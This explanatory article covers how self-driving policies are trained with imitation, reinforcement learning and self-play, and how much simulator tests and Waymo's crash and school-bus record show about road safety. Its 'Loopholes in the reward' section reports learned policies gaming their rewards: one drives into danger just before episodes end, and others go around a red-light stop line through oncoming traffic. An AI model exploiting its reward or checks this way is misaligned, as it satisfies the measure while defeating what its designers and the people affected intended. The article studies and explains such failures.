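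$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The right-hand term is the behavior cloning objective, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the left-hand term, $R$ is the reward at each step of a simulated drive, and the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count less.

The reward is the sum of two penalties. Let $d$ be the distance in meters to the nearest other vehicle, and $e$ the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. Then

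$$R_{\text{collision}} = \min(d-1,\;0), \qquad R_{\text{off-road}} = \text{clip}(-1-e,\;-2,\;0)$$

where "clip" keeps the result between −2 and 0. A car that passes a parked van at 1.2 meters loses nothing. At 50 centimeters it loses 0.5 per step, and if it touches the van it loses 1. The off-road penalty also starts one meter before the edge. It reaches 1 at the edge and 2 one meter beyond it.

These one-meter offsets let the policy learn from near misses as well as crashes. In a smaller experiment, Lu and colleagues replaced the two penalties with a plain −1 for any collision or departure from the road, and the policy failed more often. Neither version accounts for speed, so brushing the van at walking pace incurs the same penalty per step as hitting it at 11 meters per second.

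A second network, the critic, learns to predict the total reward $Q$ that will follow an action. Its prediction should agree with the reward received now plus its own prediction for the next step:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \approx R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - \log\pi(a_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\big]$$

The logarithm is a bonus for keeping the policy's actions varied. The policy then shifts toward actions for which the critic predicts a higher total, so RL, unlike MGAIL, doesn't need a differentiable simulator.

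Lu and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.92 per time step. If a step lasts a fifteenth of a second, as in their recordings, a collision two seconds away counts only 8% as much as an immediate one. Training therefore gives little weight to avoiding collisions well in advance.

The cloning term of the objective is averaged only over recorded states, while the reward term is averaged over every state the policy reaches. On an ordinary street these states overlap, and the recordings provide plenty of guidance. When the car is half a meter from a van, in a position no expert ever reached, the cloning term provides almost no guidance and the policy learns mainly from the reward. As with MGAIL, though, the policy can't practice with a hazard that is missing from the recordings.

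### Fewer failures in hard segments, less progress

The table compares policies trained on the hardest tenth of the data. A failure is a collision or leaving the road, and progress is relative to the expert on the full test set.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of test segments | Failures, full test set | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGAIL | 4.21 ± 0.95% | 2.45 ± 0.35% | 96.6% |
| SAC (reward only) | 4.33 ± 0.47% | 5.60 ± 0.86% | 71.1% |
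| BC-SAC | 2.59 ± 0.31% | 2.81 ± 0.26% | 87.6% |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL. The difference is probably real, since it is nearly three times its standard error, but each method had only three training runs. On the full test set, BC-SAC failed slightly more often, which could be chance. The difference was much clearer when both methods trained on all 6.4 million segments, with BC-SAC failing in 3.35% of the full test set and MGAIL in 2.48%. The reward helped in dangerous segments and may have made ordinary driving a little worse.

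BC-SAC also covered less distance, so part of its safety may come from overcautious driving. Lu and colleagues found that a small extra reward for progress made the policy drive much farther without a major loss of safety, but a large one made it less safe.

SAC, which learned from the reward alone, shows why the recordings are still useful. Both penalties are zero for a car standing in an empty lane, so nothing in the reward favors moving. The policy covered only 71% of the expert's distance, and it swerved and accelerated abruptly. Yet when trained on all 6.4 million segments, it failed in 5.29% of the hardest test segments, a lower rate than the imitation methods MGAIL (7.28%) and behavior cloning (9.74%).

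The reward also reduced the need for recordings. BC-SAC failed in 3.61% of the hardest test segments after training on the 40,000 hardest segments, and in 3.72% after training on the full set, which is 160 times larger. But the policies trained on the smaller set made less progress, covering only 75% of the expert's distance on average, with large differences between runs.

### What kinds of failure remained?

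Lu and colleagues sorted failures from the hardest 1% and 10% of test segments by type. The counts add up to 40 for each method, so they show the mix of failures but not how often each method failed.

| Type of failure | MGAIL | BC-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Clips something beside the car | 16 | 8 |
| Drives into another vehicle | 8 | 7 |
| Leaves the road | 8 | 2 |
| Enters another lane and collides | 0 | 7 |
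| Runs a red light and collides | 2 | 1 |
| Another road user hits the car after it departs from the recording | 6 | 15 |

The reward worked best on the errors it penalizes most directly, such as clipping, which barely affects an imitation loss. The seven collisions in other lanes are a new problem. The reward has no term for lane-keeping, so the policy had learned to stay in its lane only by imitating the experts.

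The 15 cases in the last row come from log playback. If all failures in the hardest 1% of segments had the same mix of types, excluding log-playback failures would leave a failure rate of 3.6% for MGAIL and 1.6% for BC-SAC. BC-SAC's rate would then be 55% lower than MGAIL's, instead of 38% lower. The simulated results may therefore understate the reward's benefit.

But some of these collisions could happen on a real street. In one segment, the reward-only policy slowed down in the middle of an intersection and a car hit it from behind. A real driver might or might not have stopped in time. Log playback can't show which, and Lu and colleagues suggest using reactive agents in both training and testing.

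### Sixteen years of practice in recorded scenes

The amount of simulated practice can grow much faster than the amount of recorded driving. In *Scaling Is All You Need*, Harmel, Paras and colleagues (2023) trained policies at the robotaxi company Zoox. Each policy first learned to imitate human driving recorded in San Francisco, then practiced in simulations of the recorded scenes for 2.5 billion steps of reinforcement learning, or about 16 years of driving. The policy earned a reward for progress. A collision, a red-light or stop-line violation, or leaving the route ended the drive with a large penalty, so the policy could not offset the penalty for running a red light by driving farther.

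The researchers varied the network size and the amount of recorded driving but kept the amount of practice the same. The table shows how often the policies collided or left the route in 10,000 randomly chosen ten-second segments.

| Network size | 600 hours | 2,000 hours | 6,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 million parameters | 3.12% | 2.27% | 1.38% |
| 2.5 million | 1.92% | 1.19% | 1.14% |
| 25 million | not tested | 1.35% | 0.88% |

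More recordings made simulated practice more useful, and the largest network needed the most recordings to show its advantage. Imitation is similar, in that the network and the data should grow together. But in simulated practice each recording is also a scene to practice in, and 6,000 hours provide ten times the variety of 600.

The largest policy had a failure rate of 19.85% with cloning alone and 0.88% after RL. Harmel and colleagues note that 0.88% is 64% lower than the 2.45% failure rate of Lu and colleagues' MGAIL policy. The comparison is loose because the two companies used different test segments, and Harmel and colleagues chose the best version of each policy on the same segments they used to report results. Harmel and colleagues' cloned policy was also unusually poor, since Lu and colleagues' cloned policy had a failure rate of only 3.64% on a similar test.

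Without the cloning stage, the 2.5-million-parameter network still failed in about 2% of segments after all 2.5 billion steps of RL. The same network with cloning reached that failure rate after a fifth of the steps and ended up safer.

Harmel and colleagues estimate that once a policy fails in less than 1% of segments, only about 60 of the 6,000 hours are still relevant to making it safer. They suggest collecting far more data and showing the policy difficult scenes more often, as Bronstein and colleagues did for imitation.

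Newer camera-based models, such as Poutine and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, also go through RL after imitation. Alpamayo still had many collisions in *OpenLongTail*'s test, so a model can be unsafe in unusual situations even after RL, though the test doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

### Learning to drive without human examples

Self-play uses no recordings. Copies of the same policy control all the road users in a simulated town, and each copy learns from what happens to it. Unlike recorded traffic, the other drivers react to the policy and improve as it improves.

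Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used self-play on a large scale at Apple. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometers, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The roads came from eight artificial maps with only 136 kilometers of lanes, which the simulator randomly stretched, flipped and skewed.

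Each road user is rewarded for reaching its destination and staying in its lane, and penalized for collisions, red-light violations and harsh braking, among other things. The weights differ between road users, and each one has access only to its own. Most of the resulting traffic is orderly, but some drivers ignore red lights and a few drive against the traffic. Wrong-way cars may be almost absent from a fleet's recordings, but researchers can make them as common as they like in this kind of training.

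GIGAFLOW filters the experience it learns from. Its critic predicts how well each moment will turn out, and training discards up to 80% of the moments in which the action made almost no difference to that prediction. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues introduced this filter because orderly driving in a straight line would otherwise dominate training, as it does a fleet's records.

They then tested a single policy on three established benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best earlier method on each. In Waymax, which uses scenes from Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or the scenario began with two objects overlapping.

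In GIGAFLOW's own traffic, the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents. But copies of the policy controlled all the other vehicles, and the test used settings that put safety first and less random disturbance than in training. In Waymax, there were five avoidable collisions in 44,097 scenarios, or about one every 20 hours if each scenario lasts eight seconds. The two tests count different events, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap illustrates how much a collision rate depends on the other drivers.

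That much simulated experience may not be necessary. *CaRL* (2025) reports that its policy scored 93.1 on a nuPlan test with a thousandth of the simulated experience of GIGAFLOW's policy, which scored 93.8. Total computation was similar, because GIGAFLOW's simulator is much faster.

### Half an hour of human driving

A policy trained only with copies of itself may drive in ways that people don't expect. If it is rewarded only for reaching its destination without crashing, it might drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving data is needed to prevent this.

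They first cloned a small amount of human driving to get a reference policy $\pi_H$. Then they trained a new policy from scratch through self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. To the usual RL loss they added a penalty for departing from the reference:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_H(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o)\big)\big]$$

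Here $o$ is what the policy observes. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and it is large if the new policy almost never does something that the reference often does. BC-SAC compares the policy with human driving only in recorded states, while this penalty applies in every state the policy reaches.

The baseline was pure imitation with CAT-K, the closed-loop fine-tuning that keeps a policy near the recorded driving. The table shows the share of 10,000 new scenes in which each policy caused a collision under log playback.

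| Human driving used | Imitation with CAT-K | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 52 days | 1.6% | – |

More data made imitation safer in this test, but with diminishing returns. A power law fitted to the collision rates at 30 hours and 52 days of data has an exponent of about 0.19, close to the 0.188 that the Li Auto study found for path error. At that rate, imitation would need about ten years of recorded driving to bring collisions down to 0.7%. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, and a larger network might do better.

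Beyond around 30 minutes, more human data did not improve self-play. The first 30 minutes cut at-fault collisions by two thirds and made the remaining ones much less severe. Out of 10,000 scenes, roughly 50 ended in an impact that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour when no human data was used, compared with about one when 30 minutes were used.

The policy without human data also rushed. It finished its drives in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the policy with the reference, and it squeezed through narrow gaps. RL encourages rushing because discounting makes a reward worth more the sooner it arrives.

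The method used more recorded data than that half hour. Waymo's dataset also supplied the maps, starting positions and destinations for the simulated scenes. These come from real traffic too, though they are much cheaper to collect than expert driving.

The policies were also less reliable in difficult situations. In the 200 hardest interactive scenes, they caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8% of cases. They still did better than the alternatives, and some of the collisions were almost unavoidable because a recorded car cut abruptly into the lane.

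*SPACeR* (2025) also keeps self-play close to human behavior, but with a much larger reference. It trains its policies with a reward from a large model of human driving. This again requires a large record of human driving, although the policies still practice through self-play.

### From boxes to camera images

All of these self-play policies receive exact positions from the simulator. Rowe and colleagues used self-play to train a teacher for camera-based policies, running it for 25 billion steps in scenes that started from nuPlan recordings. A camera-based student then learned from the teacher in a simulated world of plain boxes. Afterward, they adapted the student's vision to real photographs, using pairs that showed the same scene as a photograph and as boxes. The recordings supplied starting scenes and images, but the student never copied a human driver's path.

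The baseline was the same network trained by imitating people. The test, HUGSIM, reconstructs real scenes as realistic images for the policy to drive through. Scores are out of 100.

| Difficulty | Imitation of human driving | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| Medium | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| Hard | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Extreme | 32.5 | 21.6 |
| Average | 35.7 | 38.5 |

The self-play policy had the higher average, but only because it did better in the medium scenes. The two policies were nearly equal in the hard scenes, and the imitating policy did much better in the extreme ones, where other vehicles try to cause a collision.

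Rowe and colleagues found that, in the extreme scenes, the imitating policy tends to drive fast, which lets it escape the attacking vehicles, while the self-play policy gives way and often gets stuck. Over the whole test, the imitating policy's collisions happened at an average of 5.27 meters per second and the self-play policy's at 1.95. The self-play policy may therefore be safer despite its lower score, although freezing when others drive aggressively is also a problem.

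NAVSIM-v2 is a benchmark of difficult real scenes that only partly simulates the consequences of the policy's plans. On it, self-play scored 50.1, imitation scored 48.3, and imitation with added examples of recovery from mistakes scored 54.7. So imitation with different demonstrations can still compete with simulated practice.

The teacher also acts on information the student lacks. It brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, and the student has to copy this even though its camera shows only the van. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training a policy without a teacher. The policy learns by self-play directly from simple drawn images, over 50 billion steps and about 35 million kilometers. It learned to slow down where its view ends and to speed up again when the road is clear, a caution that a teacher with complete information has no reason to show.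 Yin and colleagues have not yet adapted the policy to real photographs.

### Loopholes in the reward

A policy learns what the reward measures, which may differ from what its designers wanted. Harmel and colleagues at first gave their policy the time left in each practice drive. It learned to get into dangerous situations just before the end, because the drive would stop before the crash. They fixed this by giving the remaining time only to the network that predicts rewards.

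*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports a similar loophole in a system like GIGAFLOW that the researchers built on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their simulator penalized a car for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the car's own lane, so some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected in the CARLA simulator. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA, unlike the researchers' simulator, also penalizes a car that has passed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

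The policies had no incentive to stop at stop signs either, because the map didn't distinguish them from yield signs. In 62% of 117 stop-sign violations, the car had no other vehicle to yield to, but in 14% it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

One of their policies scored 29 out of 100 on a CARLA test where GIGAFLOW's scored 93. This shows that copying GIGAFLOW's general approach isn't enough to match its results, but not that the approach fails, because the policy trained for only 57 simulated years and its network was about a tenth the size. The two policies collided with vehicles and pedestrians at broadly similar rates, and much of the gap in scores came from breaking traffic rules and from leaving the route or getting stuck.

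Loopholes like these are easy to fix once noticed, and a simulator is a good place to find them. Combining a reward with human data also makes them less harmful, because a policy that stays close to human driving will rarely go around a red light through oncoming traffic. The seven lane collisions in Lu and colleagues' sample show that this protection is incomplete.

### Practice in the wrong world

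The more a policy practices in a simulator, the better it can adapt to the simulator's flaws. Harmel and colleagues added rules to make recorded traffic behave more realistically, but their policy learned to exploit the rules and drove worse. Cornelisse and colleagues found that policies trained only against recorded traffic caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes with such traffic. When copies of these policies drove together, they collided in 0.8 to 1.2% of scenes, while the self-play policies with at least 30 minutes of human data stayed at 0.2% or below.

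Varying the simulator during training can help a policy drive in a different one. Sisask and colleagues made each simulated car respond slightly more or less strongly to steering and acceleration, without giving the policy the size of the change. Before they added this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars handle differently. GIGAFLOW's random changes to its maps and drivers serve a similar purpose.

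It is much harder to vary things that the simulator can't represent. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated world made of boxes and lines leaves out debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting. Self-play can produce any number of aggressive drivers and awkward merges, but practice in such a world doesn't prepare a camera-based policy to recognize a mattress on the highway.

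## How far does a good test result show that a policy is safe on the road?

Testing in a simulator, like training in one, covers only the hazards the simulator includes. A simulator without mattresses in the road can't show how a policy would respond to one. Even for hazards it does include, it is hard to estimate a crash rate on real roads from a test score.

### From collisions per segment to collisions per hour

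Bronstein and colleagues' best San Francisco policy, trained with both MGAIL and behavior cloning, collided in 0.77% of ten-second segments. An hour contains 360 such segments, so even this small percentage amounts to about 2.8 collisions an hour.

For comparison, Waymo publishes a rate of injury crashes for human drivers in San Francisco, which it calculates from state police records and mileage data. The table assumes an average speed of 12.5 miles an hour, as in Waymo's scaling study.

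| Driver and event | Share of ten-second segments | Events per hour | Miles between events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy, simulated collision | 0.77% | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Replayed expert, simulated collision | 0.05% | 0.18 | 69 |
| Human drivers, injury crash | 0.00002% | 0.00008 | 149,000 |

Nearly all of the roughly 41 collisions that the simulator counted for the replayed expert must be measurement errors. The 82,198 test segments add up to about 2,900 miles, in which we would expect San Francisco drivers to have 0.02 injury crashes. Even with fifty harmless scrapes for every injury crash, that makes about one contact. Bronstein and colleagues approximate each vehicle with a box, and a box that is slightly too large or slightly misplaced can overlap its neighbor when two cars squeeze past each other.

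Replaying the expert reveals only this kind of error. The recorded traffic fits the expert's path exactly, so log playback causes collisions only when a policy drives differently from the expert. In crowded scenes with new routes, reactive agents roughly halved the same policy's collisions. If they also halved its collisions here, the policy would collide every 43 minutes instead of every 22. That assumption is probably too generous.

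The test also makes the policy look better than it is. Each segment starts with the car where the expert was, so the car's position is reset 360 times an hour, which hides errors that would otherwise build up slowly.

The biggest problem with the comparison is that it counts a touch between two boxes the same as a crash that puts someone in hospital. Real crash records have a milder version of this problem. A federal order requires Waymo to report any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property, and Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) counts 797 such crashes in six months. But Waymo's figures imply about 180 injury crashes in its whole driverless history. In 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour.

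The policy also drove without the safety checks a real car would have. The gap of about 33,000 times in the table therefore doesn't predict how often a car using this policy would injure someone, but it does suggest that the policy is very far from ready to drive by itself.

### How many miles without a crash are enough?

Suppose a better policy drives through a whole test without a single failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, and there is a simple way to work out how far above. If the chance of failure in each segment is $p$ and the segments are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ segments is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

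$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,200 segments without a failure, we can use the rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/1,200, or 0.25%. That still allows almost one failure per hour.

The rule also applies to miles. Across the five areas that Waymo analyzes, its human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it does better. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the benchmark is 0.21 per million miles, so the fleet would have to drive 14 million miles without such a crash.

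Deaths alone are much rarer. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report that Lu and colleagues cite, used the US rate at the time of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, it takes 275 million miles without a death to show that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% takes far more driving, because the margin depends on the number of deaths $k$:

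$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{k}} = 0.2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \approx 96$$

At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which is not yet enough to analyze fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). The software has changed over those miles, and the calculation strictly applies to one fixed system. Miles driven by an old version count as evidence for a new one only if there is reason to think that the new version drives at least as well.

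Infobae raises a different objection that matters less than it seems to, which is that Waymo's mileage is tiny compared with the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year. Waymo gives an example with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 117. The margin of error depends almost entirely on the 34 crashes. Once the human sample exceeds 100 million miles, enlarging it to trillions makes practically no difference.

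### What 1,200 hard segments can and can't show

Lu and colleagues' hardest test set contains about 1,200 segments. BC-SAC, their method that adds a safety reward to cloning, failed in 2.59% of them (about 31), and MGAIL failed in 4.21% (about 51). Both methods were tested on the same segments, so if the sample happened to contain many blocked lanes, both failure rates would rise and the difference between them would change less. This makes a small test set reasonably good for ranking methods.

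The test is much worse at measuring how safe the winning policy is. Another sample of 1,200 equally hard segments could easily change BC-SAC's score by half a percentage point. Lu and colleagues trained each policy three times, which shows how much the result depends on luck in training. But all three versions drove the same segments, so the repetition doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of segments.

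Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the policy is safe on the road. By the rule of three, its failure rate in hard segments could still be as high as 0.25%. If the other 99% of driving never caused a failure, the policy might still fail once every 111 hours, or every 1,400 miles, while human drivers in San Francisco go 149,000 miles between injury crashes. Ruling out more than one failure per 149,000 miles would require testing about 129,000 hard segments without a failure.

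The test set also covers very little driving. If its 1,200 segments are the hardest 1%, they were chosen from about 120,000 segments, which cover roughly 4,200 miles. A hazard that occurs once every 100,000 miles has about a 4% chance of appearing in those miles. So even a fair sample of hard driving could include no car coming the wrong way down a one-way street.

### Hazards that the difficulty score misses

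The difficulty score adds its own bias. The network that produces it learned from an earlier planner's simulated failures, so it can recognize new segments that resemble them. If a hazard is unlike anything the earlier planner failed on, nothing in the network's training would lead it to score the segment highly, and the segment may never reach the hard test set.

The simulation omits any hazard that the perception system failed to detect. If the system missed a mattress on the road, every planner drives through that spot without a simulated collision, and the segment looks easy.

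A test can miss less obvious failures, such as driving past a stopped school bus. In the US, drivers must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Lu and colleagues list vehicles, road layout, traffic lights and the route among their policies' inputs, but not a bus's stop arm. Their failure measure counts only collisions and leaving the road. A policy that drove past the bus while a child waited on the pavement would count as a success and would also score well on progress.

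Using this score to choose both the training data and the test makes the problem worse. Training then concentrates on known kinds of failure, and the test confirms that these have become rarer, but the results provide little evidence about other kinds. In a random sample of driving, any hazard can at least appear in proportion to its frequency, although the chance is tiny for the rarest ones.

### What Waymo's cars rely on besides demonstrations

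Waymo describes its current approach, which doesn't rely on imitation alone, in two blog posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. The posts are the company's own account and don't measure how much each part of the approach contributes to safety.

According to the posts, the driving model is trained by reinforcement learning in a closed-loop simulator, where other road users react to what it does. A separate model, the Critic, checks driving in simulation and on the road for traffic violations and uncomfortable braking as well as danger, so it covers more than the difficulty score does. A vision-language model helps interpret unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, this model can prompt the car to take another route.

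Waymo also makes a strong case for fleet data. It used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless cars have now covered far more miles, and it argues that simulation and test drivers can't replace this experience. The scale matters for rare events. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that the company's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so they would encounter a hazard that occurs once every 100,000 miles about 40 times a week.

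Waymo uses the Critic to find poor driving, generates a better response to each event, and trains the model on the improved version, rather than simply adding all of this driving to the demonstrations. It then tests the result in simulation and puts it through a safety review before release. This training is closer to DAgger than to plain behavior cloning, because the corrections start from situations that the system's own driving led to. More miles help partly because they expose more mistakes to correct.

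Before the car follows a planned path, a separate onboard validation layer checks it against physical limits and traffic laws. If the path risks a collision or breaks a limit, the layer is supposed to stop the car from following it. Bronstein and colleagues had suggested a similar design in 2022, in which a learned policy proposes a path and the rest of the planner mostly verifies it.

If such a layer detected in advance 99% of the collisions of a policy that has 2.8 an hour, and always had a safe alternative, the car would collide once every 36 hours instead of every 22 minutes. That is still far too often, so the policy itself also has to be good.

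The layer also needs to catch the policy's mistakes. If 5% of the policy's collisions involve objects that the perception system missed, and the layer depends on the same perception, it can prevent at most 95% of the collisions. Waymo calls its layer independent, but the foundation model that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them, so some errors may affect both the policy and the layer. Testing the policy or the layer alone can't measure how often this happens.

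### The crash record on public roads

Waymo last updated its crash comparison on September 24, 2026. It covers driving without a human driver through the end of June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The rates are per million miles and include crashes that were someone else's fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
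| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is impressive even at the low end.

Waymo raises the human crash rate in its benchmark because people don't report every crash to the police. It assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

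An earlier version of the analysis went through peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo's summary of that paper, which covers 56.7 million miles, reports 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did its own study and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according to Clubic.

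According to Infobae, some critics argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human driver, who may be distracted or in an old car, mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that overall safety figures can serve as publicity and make unusual cases seem less important. David Harkey, president of the IIHS, accepts that the cars are safer at a limited scale but considers current data collection too weak to monitor a large expansion.

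The reduction also varies a lot by crash type. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end injury crashes, the numbers are 169 and 88, and those 88 are about half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures don't separate crashes where the Waymo car was struck from those where it struck another vehicle, but they are still a reason not to dismiss every simulated rear-end collision as a product of log playback.

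### Stopped school buses

A low crash rate doesn't rule out a persistent fault in one rare situation. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) after media reports of the incident. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo vehicles and Atlanta's public schools documented six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

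Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus but set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo had already updated every affected car. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

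The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board is examining incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA said it had opened a review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

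That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to notice the violation and report it, and the period includes the summer holidays. It would be more useful to know how many stopped school buses the cars have met since the last fix, because miles driven on streets without school buses don't test it. If a car used to set off too early at one bus in 100, it would take about 300 correct stops in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

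More demonstrations might not have prevented the problem. The recall report's description of the defect also mentions features designed to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles. If one of those contributed, the fault lay partly in the system's design. None of this would appear in the crash table either, unless a car hit someone.

Another investigation concerns a crash on January 23, 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA, Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. A careful human driver might have hit the child too, or might have driven more slowly past a row of double-parked cars at drop-off time. Neither a single crash nor an average over 271 million miles is enough to determine which.

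### Why the road record can't isolate the effect of data

Waymo has more driving data than it did a few years ago, but if its cars crash less, the extra data is only one possible reason. The cars also have newer models, more simulated practice and other safety checks, and they use lidar, radar and detailed maps. A change in where they drive could also reduce crashes.

A fleet's crash rate can fall mostly because its cars are driving in places where people crash less, as Waymo's last two updates show. Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, the fleet added about 51 million miles. The published totals imply roughly 27 injury crashes in those miles, or 0.5 per million, compared with 0.7 in all the driving before. The human benchmark was also lower for the new miles, at about 3.2 per million instead of 3.9, so the reduction relative to human drivers was 83% instead of 82%.

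A company could isolate the effect of training data by training two versions of its policy, one on much more driving data than the other, and assigning them to its cars at random. If the extra data reduced injury crashes by 20% from Waymo's current rate, the experiment would need about 530 million miles from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. At 4 million miles a week for the whole fleet, that would take about five years, and neither version could change during that time.
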